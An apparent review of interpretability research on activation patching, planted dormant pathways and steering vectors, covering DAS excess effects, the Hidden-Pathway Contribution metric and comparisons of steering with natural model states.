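The learned residual-stream direction in GPT-2 raises a similar question. Patching it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, but patching the whole residual stream at the same place, which includes that direction, removed only 123.6%. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz explained how this can happen. They use whole-state patching, which involves no training, as the reference for any learned patch at the same site.

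Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, the effect of adding Δ is approximately w·Δ. If a researcher splits Δ into a patched part p and a remainder q at right angles to it, then

w·Δ = w·p + w·q

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

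In two dimensions, take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w adds (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of about 1.21. The rest of Δ is (0.146, −0.354), which has an effect of about −0.21. Patching along this direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching because it moves the second coordinate, which the change of input did not. The larger effect does not mean that this direction represents the changed feature more cleanly.

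If the output responds only to the second coordinate, with w = (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along the halfway direction adds (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 0.5. Patching the remainder, (0.5, −0.5), as well would cancel that effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the disputed illusion has this form, with a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one. By the same arithmetic, the unpatched remainder of GPT-2's MLP activation would have an effect of about −55 percentage points, since 46.7 − 55 is roughly −8, but this is only an estimate because the changes there are not small.

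DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the target word's probability rises, even after the patched model gives that word a higher probability than the unedited model does on the source sentence.

Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating linguistic features by how far their patches move the output. Across its 29 tasks, DAS typically scored 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. The released code mixed up token positions in 19 tasks. In the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size. The other methods did so in only 76 of 600 cases, and unlike DAS, their training does not reward a larger effect. When each method's score on arbitrary labels was subtracted, a control included in CausalGym, DAS typically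 beat whole-state patching only in the two smallest models.

A published result on sentiment is less clear. Tigges and colleagues reported that patching a single DAS direction in Pythia-1.4b achieved 109.8% of the effect of changing the input. Their code patched the direction at every position in a layer. Patching the whole state at those positions gives exactly 100%. A rerun gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Across seven models, the interval included 100% in six and lay below it in one. The 9.8 points above 100% in the original result may therefore be due to chance.

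### Changing only the training objective

If the objective causes the excess, a different objective should remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models at the readout, the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. With cross-entropy, DAS typically reached 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. They then trained from the same initial directions but penalized the squared distance from the effect of replacing the input. The trained directions typically produced an effect within about 3% of that target.

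They also tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six smaller models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching in 16,489 of them. Training DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching at each site removed most of the difference.

Training partly explains that last result, since a method trained to hit a number should come close to it. A comparison of directions found without training is more informative. Outside the names task, patching along the average difference between two classes of input had 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. The excess over whole-state patching therefore comes from the choice of direction, and training with cross-entropy favours directions that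 produce it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check with three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the layer, and keep the larger contribution as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that reference, and attribute any excess to the direction the objective chose.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

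They also suggest repeating the patch with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the unpatched run. In their film-review example, this check supports DAS at the word "sweet" in layer 8, where the learned patch had 0.53 times the effect of changing the review and the reference was 0.54. At "cherished" in layer 10, DAS reached 0.86 while the reference was 0.10, and fixing attention reduced DAS to 0.09.

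### Which effects need a dormant pathway

An edit at the readout can't activate any later neuron or attention head, because only a rescaling step and the conversion to logits remain. DAS edits there still had up to three times the effect of changing the input, so an unusually large effect alone is not evidence of a dormant pathway. It also doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, since patching the well-validated residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

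A patch can also work through a dormant pathway when its effect is of normal size. In the three-unit network, patching v and patching the whole activation both give 5, because the remainder, (2, −2, 4), contributes −4 through the dormant unit and +4 through the true one. The addition rule can't settle the dispute over GPT-2's MLP either, because it gives the same total whether the patch activates an idle direction or separates two real signals that normally cancel.

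Geometry explains only part of the excess inside the network. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the excess across the six smaller models. At "cherished", the learned patch made a later head attend more from the end of the sentence to that word. Such a patch can increase attention to a site even where copying the whole activation leaves attention unchanged.

The best candidates for dormant pathways are the 4,300 tested sites where whole-state patching had no clear positive effect but DAS still changed the output. Most of these changes were small, typically 4% of the effect of changing the input. Three quarters of their combined effect depended on attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz liken these changes to the pernicious divergence that Grant and colleagues describe, but leave open whether some other input could activate the same pathways.

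## Experiments with pathways planted on purpose

The dispute over GPT-2's MLP is hard to settle because nobody knows for certain which mechanism the model uses. In September 2026, Liu and Chen avoided that problem by adding their own dormant pathways to four trained language models. They could then switch the pathways off and see which successful edits had depended on them.

A similar trick had already exposed a weakness in feature visualization, which tries to show what a unit in an image network responds to by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added units with thresholds above the highest value that natural images produced, so the network classified photographs exactly as accurately as before. Generated images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they switched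 on the added units, and all 512 units in one layer then seemed to respond to almost the same picture.

### Why plant a pathway in a trained model

Researchers can also build a whole network whose mechanism is known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, a benchmark based on Tracr, retrains the compiled models so that their weights and activations look more like those of ordinary models, while the components that carry out the program stay the same. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses these models because the program specifies each component's role.

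But compiled models may be too simple for dormant pathways to matter. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effect of patching one component depends on which input the rest of the model is processing. Suppose switching a component between its values for two inputs changes the output by 3 when the rest of the model processes the first input, but by 1 when it processes the second. The difference, 2, is the interaction. This interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs in 99 of InterpBench's 129 compiled programs, so the effects added up.

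A unit that fires only when an edited value occurs with an unedited value it never normally accompanies would produce an interaction of this kind, so models with almost no interactions are a poor place to study such units. The count covers only the compiled programs, and retraining may restore some interactions. Adding a pathway to a trained model avoids that uncertainty, because the rest of the computation is already that of a real model.

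### Units that stay off on every benchmark prompt

Liu and Chen used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was subject-verb agreement, using the example of the keys and the cabinet. The other was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The gender prompts combine 20 pairs of nouns, 20 places and 12 verbs. They kept only the prompt pairs that a model answered correctly with a logit difference above 1. They edited the residual stream at the subject or at the last token and placed the pathway two or four layers later.

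Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP at the last token, u is a direction of length one and b is the threshold. The threshold is the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, plus a gap of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. For example, if u·x never exceeds 2.5 on the benchmark and the gap is 0.4, the threshold is 2.9. The unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, but an edit that raises u·x to 3.9 gives it an activity of 1.

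Every configuration had 24 such units. Half of them read directions along which the MLP's input varies a lot, so an edit can trigger them by pushing a normal signal too far. The other half read directions along which the input hardly varies, much like the dormant direction in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. Four families differ in where the signal goes once a unit fires:

| Family | Where the signal goes | What changes in the later neurons |
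|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that add directly to the score of an answer or a random word | A unit that is always off switches on |
| Hijack | One existing neuron with a strong effect on the answer | That neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of them leave their natural range |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, with each one's activity cut off at the ends of its natural range | Only the combination of values is new |

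The full study covers about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations, which differ in model, task, edited position, type of pathway and random seed. The interventions include whole-state patches, mean-difference vectors at up to five times their normal strength, and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen compared the result of each edit with the pathway on and with it off. They call an edit a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only with the pathway on.

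A looser label, pathway-dominated, applies when the pathway supplies more than half of the margin between the two answers. If removing the pathway reduces an edit's margin from 3 to 1, the edit is pathway-dominated, but it is not a wrong-mechanism success because the answer stays the same.

These labels are exact, but the pathways are easy to trigger. Their thresholds lie less than one standard deviation above the highest natural value. Going one standard deviation past the threshold shifts the logit difference by about 3, which multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 20. Training may rarely create dormant pathways this strong and this close to natural values. We can use the benchmark to test detection methods, but not to estimate how often such pathways occur.

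### Measuring how much of the answer depends on unusual activity

In an ordinary model there is no switch to turn off. For that case, Liu and Chen devised Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which measures how much of an edit's effect disappears when later neurons have to stay within their normal range. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on unedited prompts and record the range of every later neuron, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
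2. Edit the activation, and note the model's answer and its margin.
3. Repeat the edited run, but move any later neuron that is outside its range for that answer back to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers respond to the corrected values.
4. Divide the margin lost by the median margin on unedited prompts. If the margin grew, the score is zero.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An edit makes a model prefer "she" by 3 logits, and the median margin on unedited prompts is 4. Two later neurons affect the answer:

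| | Range on natural "she" prompts | After the edit | After clamping | Logits per unit of activity | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

Clamping leaves a margin of 3 − 5 = −2, so the answer returns to "he". The score is 5/4 = 1.25, so the unusual activity contributed more than a typical margin.

HPC covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention or through another position. In the two largest models, it also covered only every second layer after the edit, plus the layer with the planted pathway.

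The test is nearly circular for the silent family. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so step 3 switches it off, which is almost exactly how the researchers created the labels. Liu and Chen therefore treat the three families visible in single neurons as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test.

### Distance at the edited site

The obvious alternative is to measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks:

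| Test | Pathways visible in single neurons | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance to a flat surface through nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for natural variation | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the unnatural part of the edit to other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
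| Distance of later layers from natural activity | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC with range clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |

Grant and colleagues proposed the second and fourth tests. On the gender task, the first two distances scored below 0.5 for every model and every family, so successes through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. The mix of edits probably matters too, since the benchmark includes many that are deliberately too strong.

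Closeness would not be a reliable warning sign either. On agreement in the Pythia models, both distances perform near chance. Among all edits, including failed ones, larger distances do go with pathway-dominated edits, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84.

This is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens*, which combines Mahalanobis distance with effect size. Effect size does little to distinguish successful edits, because they all changed the answer.

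A better description of natural activations may not help much either. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations. They correct an edited activation by adding noise to it and having the diffusion model remove the noise, which moves the activation towards natural ones. When they passed unedited activations from an eight-billion-weight Llama model through this process, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. But the method corrects one token's activation at a time, so there is little to correct if a wrong-mechanism success already looks natural at that point. Luo and colleagues designed the method to make steered text more fluent, and it does so without weakening the steering.

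HPC works better than the site distances when an edit is unnatural but harmless. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each test to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At those thresholds, the site distances also flagged 93% to nearly 100% of harmless null-space changes. HPC flagged none, because a change that doesn't affect the next layer leaves all later neurons unchanged.

The score also depends on which neurons the test clamps. A version of HPC that clamps only neurons active in fewer than 1% of natural runs scored 0.51 to 0.77 on the hijack and distributed families. Checking whether normally silent units have switched on therefore misses many pathways that overdrive active neurons.

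HPC's score does not correspond exactly to the wrong-mechanism label. If the median margin is 4, an edit that lowers the margin from 10 to 4 scores 1.5 without changing the answer, while an edit that lowers it from 2 to −1 changes the answer but scores only 0.75. The AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 is an average over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled GPT-2's gender results instead, HPC's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.77 on the three visible families.

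Results from a single configuration are also unreliable. When Liu and Chen reran one configuration on a different GPU with the same code and seed, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### When every neuron stays in range

Range clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on in-range pathways in the three larger models. To see why, suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 2 on natural "she" prompts, but their values always add up to 2. An edit that sets both to 2 creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Both values are still within range, so clamping changes nothing and the score is zero.

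Liu and Chen tried to catch such cases by first projecting each later layer's activity onto a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activity. In the invented example, this surface is the line where the two values add up to 2, and its nearest point to (2, 2) is (1, 1). If each unit of activity adds one logit, the margin falls by 2. With a typical margin of 4, the score is 0.5.

This version reached 0.73 to 0.85 on both tasks in the Pythia models and 0.85 on agreement in Qwen. On the gender task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where 6 of 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to be scored. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem. The problem is important because language models often spread information across many neurons, and a natural dormant pathway may not show up in any single one.

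### What a trained search finds

The benchmark can also test what DAS does when a model contains an easy shortcut. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the pathways in place and counted the share of its successes that were pathway-dominated. For the three families visible in single neurons, the results were:

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
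| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

In GPT-2, DAS produced the intended pronoun in 87% to 91% of gender examples, mostly through pathways that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. Researchers would usually take accuracy that high as good evidence that they had found the mechanism. These pathways account for a smaller share of the effect for agreement, where Liu and Chen say the natural signal is strong, but the share rises in the larger models.

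DAS directions that Liu and Chen trained on the unmodified models, which lacked the planted pathways, also activated those pathways when applied at up to four times normal strength. On the gender task, 39% to 63% of the successful interventions with these directions in the Pythia models were pathway-dominated.

They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the directions with the most natural variation or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. It still changed the pronoun in 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. On agreement in the Pythia models, the pathway-dominated share was only 20% to 51%, probably because the natural signal extends beyond the excluded directions. These results support the concern that DAS will use a dormant pathway if one is easier than the natural mechanism. They don't show that trained models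 contain many such pathways, which critics of the original illusion doubted.

On GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS training that grows as later MLP activity differs more from the natural activity for the intended answer. This penalty applies to the layers after the edited site, unlike the loss that Grant and colleagues proposed, which applies at the site itself. On the gender task, the penalty reduced the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the pathway-dominated share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. DAS could find edits that produce the right answer through the model's own mechanism, and it had found edits that use the pathway instead because training did not discourage them.

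The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, which cannot reach the natural mechanism and so uses whatever else is available. With hijack pathways, for instance, the success rate fell from 66% to 17%, but all the remaining successes were pathway-dominated. The experiment also reveals little about in-range pathways on the gender task, because DAS did not rely on them in these runs even without the penalty.

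Researchers face a related problem when they test a circuit, a set of components and connections proposed as the mechanism. They usually replace the signals outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same, so the components inside may receive inputs they would not normally get. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits on four tasks in ordinary models and ten in InterpBench models. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers got the better standard score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. On a task about completing a range of years, using zeros instead raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. On one InterpBench task, also with zeros, an altered circuit scored better than the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons.

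Geng and colleagues then restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 cases they had selected, which reversed the wrong preference in 96. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contributed to the errors. However, their measure for comparing circuits also replaces signals outside the circuit, so both rankings come from disturbed models.

### The same test on unmodified models

Liu and Chen then ran HPC on the four models without planted pathways, and added the task with the two names. In every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful whole-state patches, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS edits scored above 1.

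An earlier check of an unmodified image network had a much worse result. Geirhos and colleagues compared activations from real photographs with activations from images generated by feature visualization. In the first two thirds of the layers, a generated image for a class such as "cat" differed from real cat photographs about as much as photographs of unrelated things did. But the two checks concern different kinds of disturbance. Feature visualization starts from random noise and maximizes a unit's activity, while a whole-state patch copies an activation that the model produced itself.

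The exception among the language models was restricted DAS in Qwen, which produced the 49 candidates among 154 successes on the agreement task. These candidates make up about 30% of the successes but only about 2% of all attempts. The researchers had excluded one main component of natural variation. When they excluded four, 47 of 155 successes scored above 1. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 with one component excluded and 8 of 69 with four. Some edits lost as much as six times the typical margin.

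All of these cases came from edits at the last token in layer 20 of 28. No whole-state patch there scored above 1, and only 2 of 808 ordinary DAS successes did. By the flat-surface measure, the suspicious edits were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as whole-state patches at the same site. On agreement, when the researchers excluded 32 components, only 2 of 55 successes were suspicious. Most of the candidates therefore seem to depend on directions that still vary noticeably between natural sentences. This fits the finding that they overdrive active neurons instead of activating silent ones.

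Later components can also react to clamping. Liu and Chen warn that this can make an edit seem to depend more on unusual activity than it does. If later components instead restore the answer, the edit will seem to depend less on that activity than it does.

To find out what the check would miss, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The threshold caught 80% to 94% of those that used pathways visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

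The low rates are therefore evidence mainly about visible pathways. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 restricted-DAS successes scored above 1. The check catches about nine in ten visible cases in this model, so visible pathways must be rare on these tasks. But it caught only about 1 in 1,200 in-range cases. If half of the 2,232 successes had depended on in-range pathways, we would expect it to flag about one of them.

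The natural ranges come from the same templated prompts that the researchers edited, so a high score is evidence only that the activity is unusual for these templates. The largest of the four models has about seven billion weights, far fewer than the leading language models, and none is a chat model. In a small trial on the gender task, 0 of 591 successful edits scored above 1 in the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen, and 1 of 599 did in its instruction-tuned counterpart. However, Liu and Chen gave both models plain sentences to complete instead of chat messages.

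## Steering vectors compared with the states a model reaches by itself

A prompt with a few examples of past-tense verbs makes a language model put the next verb in the past tense, and a steering vector can do the same. If the vector puts the model into roughly the state that the examples would, its success is evidence about how the model normally does the task. Mishra and colleagues proved that the two states almost surely never match exactly, so researchers need looser comparisons. They can compare the size of the edit with the size of natural changes, compare its effect with that of other edits of the same size, and test whether later layers use the edited value according to its meaning. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports all three tests.

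### Editing one bit of a running state

They began with a task whose rules they knew exactly, in which a model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one. One version uses the quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters, so i times j is k but j times i is −k. The state is one of eight values (±1, ±i, ±j and ±k), and each move multiplies it by i, j, −i or −j. The symbol (1, i, j or k) depends only on how many moves of each kind there were, but the sign also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it along the way. A second version uses the symmetries of a square, which also have eight states but a different rule for the hidden bit that corresponds to the sign.

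Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, to write out the running state, with arbitrary letters in place of the symbols. They then gave the model a correct record up to some state and edited the layer 12 activation at the sign token, without changing the written token. The edit added the difference between the average activations for the two signs, restricted to 16 of the 3,584 dimensions.

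Suppose the written state is k and the next move multiplies it by i, giving −j. If the state had been −k, the result would be j, so a model that uses the edited sign should write a plus instead of a minus. The model followed the edited sign in 80% of cases on the quaternion task and 91% on the other task. When the researchers instead edited 16 random dimensions, or dimensions outside the chosen ones, the figure was about 2%, because the model continued from the original sign.

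The researchers tested whether the edit simply pushed the model towards writing "plus" by keeping the edited state and swapping the next move. Multiplying −k by i gives j, but multiplying it by −i gives −j, so an edit that always pushed the same sign would be right for one move and wrong for the other. The model wrote the sign that fitted the actual move more often than the sign that fitted the alternative, by 57 percentage points on the quaternion task and 68 on the other.

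The edited activation might also have already contained the next answer, since the model sees the whole list of moves before it starts writing states. To test this, the researchers used the conflicting-continuation control, in which they copied an activation from another run where the state really was −k but the next sign was the opposite of the one the current move requires. The model followed the current move in 80% of quaternion cases and repeated the other run's continuation in 20%, compared with 90% and 10% on the second task. A single natural activation worked as well as the constructed edit, so the effect does not depend on averaging.

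Both controls leave open the possibility that the edit reverses the model's next answer without changing its record of the state. In both tasks, reversing the current sign always reverses the next one, so either kind of edit would pass the controls. Testing a variable with more than two values would distinguish these explanations.

Removing attention connections from the edited token to the answer gives some evidence that the model reads the value at that token. On the quaternion task, removing a single connection in layer 22 eliminated 94% of the model's preference for the edited continuation over the original, and the model then chose the two about equally often. With that connection removed, it still gave the right sign on 82% of unedited examples, so the sign may also reach the answer by other routes, including some in early layers that the edit does not reach. On the second task, no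 single connection accounted for more than 24% of the preference, but four together accounted for 69%.

A similarly trained version of Mistral-7B also followed the edited value, in 93% and 94% of cases. Models trained on the same moves and final answers, but without the intermediate states, stayed near 50%. Training on written states therefore created the editable value. This shows that a model can have such a value and what the evidence for it looks like, but not that models store politeness or refusal in the same way.

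In a further test, the Qwen models wrote the whole record themselves. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edit in 72% of quaternion cases and 85% of the others. This persistence is limited evidence, because once a model has written the changed sign, it can read it back from its own text.

### Function vectors and the size of natural changes

Function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced, steer a model with the output of its own attention heads. To build one, a researcher writes prompts with ten worked examples, such as English words and their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A shuffled version of each prompt pairs the same words with the wrong translations. The researcher then finds the heads whose average output on the correct prompts most helps the model answer the shuffled ones correctly. The average output of these heads,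 multiplied by a chosen strength, is the steering vector.

Shih and colleagues tested one function vector for translation in Llama-3.1-8B and one for changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B. They chose a layer and strength where steering worked well, then applied the vectors to 64 new shuffled prompts per model. They measured how much each edit raised the log-odds of the right answer against a wrong answer from the same task.

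As a reference, they copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt into every layer from the chosen one onwards. Since this includes the last layer, it is almost the same as replacing the prompt. It typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. The other results are fractions of that gain in log-odds:

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
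|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations that the correct and shuffled prompts produce at the chosen layer. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, while the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, at 210.8 and 20.2. The function vectors had almost no effect when scaled down to the natural length, and the model's own activation from the correct prompt also had almost no effect.

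These results rule out the simple account that the vector restores the activation the correct examples would have produced at that layer. There was already some reason to doubt it, because the vectors come from heads in later layers than those where the researchers add them, and on an ordinary prompt the output of those heads can't reach the earlier layer.

The model may still have a natural state for the task even though the transplant failed. The researchers replaced only the last token's activation, so the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt. If later layers gather information about the task from the examples, they would read the wrong pairs again after the edit. The model could also represent the task across several positions, or work it out later.

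In another test, Shih and colleagues checked whether the model quickly turns the vector into a task state of its own. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had built its own task state in between, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, across four tasks, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect until late in the network (blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama). This suggests the later layers continue to depend on the added vector. However, if some layers had already partly cancelled the vector, subtracting all of it would have been a new edit in the opposite direction.

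Function vectors may also work differently in different models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final conversion into word scores to an activation from an earlier layer. Steering with function vectors greatly changed which answers could be decoded with the lens in Mistral but barely changed them in Llama and Gemma, although steering worked equally well in all three. The lens misses anything the final conversion can't yet decode, so the vectors may have changed Llama and Gemma in ways it does not detect.

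A ratio of 77 doesn't prove that the vector used a dormant pathway, because we can't tell from an edit's size alone which units it activates. But an explanation based on natural states has to account for why the natural change was too small to work.

How large a steering vector seems also depends on what its length is compared with. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides the vector's length by the average length of the unedited activations at that layer. This makes strengths comparable across layers and models, but a vector that is small by this measure can still be much larger than natural changes in the activations. For example, if activations have a length of 50 and the natural change between two prompts has a length of 1, a vector of length 10 is a fifth as long as the activations but ten times as long as the natural change.

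### Other directions of the same size

If any edit as large as the function vector has the same effect, the vector's direction reveals little about the task. Shih and colleagues therefore stretched four other directions to the same length:

| Direction at the function vector's length | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for this task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
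| Average natural change from other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the translation vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did at least as well as the one for the past tense. The scoring may partly explain this, because it compares the right past-tense verb with the past tense of some other verb. An edit that only drew attention back to the verb in the question could therefore raise the score without containing anything about tense.

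The two settings differ in task, layer and strength as well as in model, and Shih and colleagues warn against reading the contrast as a general difference between Qwen and Llama. Each comparison also uses only one task per model, and the researchers chose those tasks because steering worked on them.

Raj tested a wider range: 109 combinations of behaviour, layer and strength in four chat models, using the usual difference between average activations. The behaviours included refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On new questions, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. Three kinds of control had average effects near zero:

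- random directions of the same length;
- directions built from the same examples, but with the two sides of each pair swapped at random;
- random directions at a strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did.

The last control is the most demanding because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees. The results are good evidence that the direction matters. But a direction that works through a dormant pathway can also be specific, as Liu and Chen's planted pathways show. Raj does not treat specificity as proof that the direction is the model's own representation of the behaviour.

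A fair comparison needs several random directions, because one might lower the measured outcome and another might raise it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the language model OLMo, a single random direction lowered the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The chosen direction still had much larger effects when measured against the random one, from +23.7 to −17.8 points at the lower of those strengths.

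*Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotation in fully random planes had little or no effect in five of six models, but the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed erratically, so researchers have to measure how sensitive each model is to arbitrary edits.

### Keeping edits near natural activations

Steering usually moves an activation in a straight line, even if the model's natural activations lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares straight and curved paths using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged the activations for each answer in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B and drew a smooth curve, or manifold, through the averages. The seven days formed a loop in calendar order.

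They then replaced the model's activation with successive points between two days. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day.

The researchers measured how natural the answers were by fitting a second curve to the model's unedited answer probabilities and calculating how far each path deviated from it. The total deviation was 0.34 for curved paths between weekdays and 0.93 for straight ones. For ages, it was 5.21 for curved paths and 13.49 for straight ones. Across four tasks, straight paths deviated 2.8 times as far on average.

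They also searched for activations that would make the answers follow the natural sequence. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match). The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. This is stronger evidence that the curve matters, because they searched for natural outputs instead of natural activations. However, only a few layers remain after layer 28, so the activations there are already closely tied to the answers.

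Staying on the curve mainly protects the quality of the output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the model's preference for one kind of answer from its ability to produce a sensible answer at all. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a positive and a negative version of the same answer, they calculate

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

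Suppose a model gives a favourable restaurant review a probability of 0.3 and an unfavourable one 0.1 before steering, and 0.09 and 0.01 after strong steering. The favourable review goes from three times as likely as the unfavourable one to nine times as likely, but the chance of getting either review falls from 40% to 10%. In Gemma and Qwen models, Xu and colleagues found that preference rose with steering strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

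They explain the decline by assuming that natural activations lie near a manifold and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that manifold. Curves based on this assumption fit the results well, which supports the explanation, but other processes that get worse as steering strength increases could produce similar curves.

An edit can stay close to natural activations and still use the wrong pathway, as Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways. A natural activation for Thursday may also conflict with the other activations in a run whose answer is Monday.

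Moving an activation to a state the model reaches by itself doesn't guarantee an effect either, as the transplant in Shih's experiment shows. The weekday experiments don't show whether the model would calculate with an edited day, because the researchers changed the answer itself. They leave edits to intermediate values, such as the one in the quaternion task, for future work.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

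Another approach is to train the edit to reproduce the changes that a real prompt causes. *Steer Like the LLM* compares activations on the same response text with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed activations strongly at some tokens, particularly at the ends of sentences and where the response could have taken a different turn, and barely changed them at others. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector at every token.

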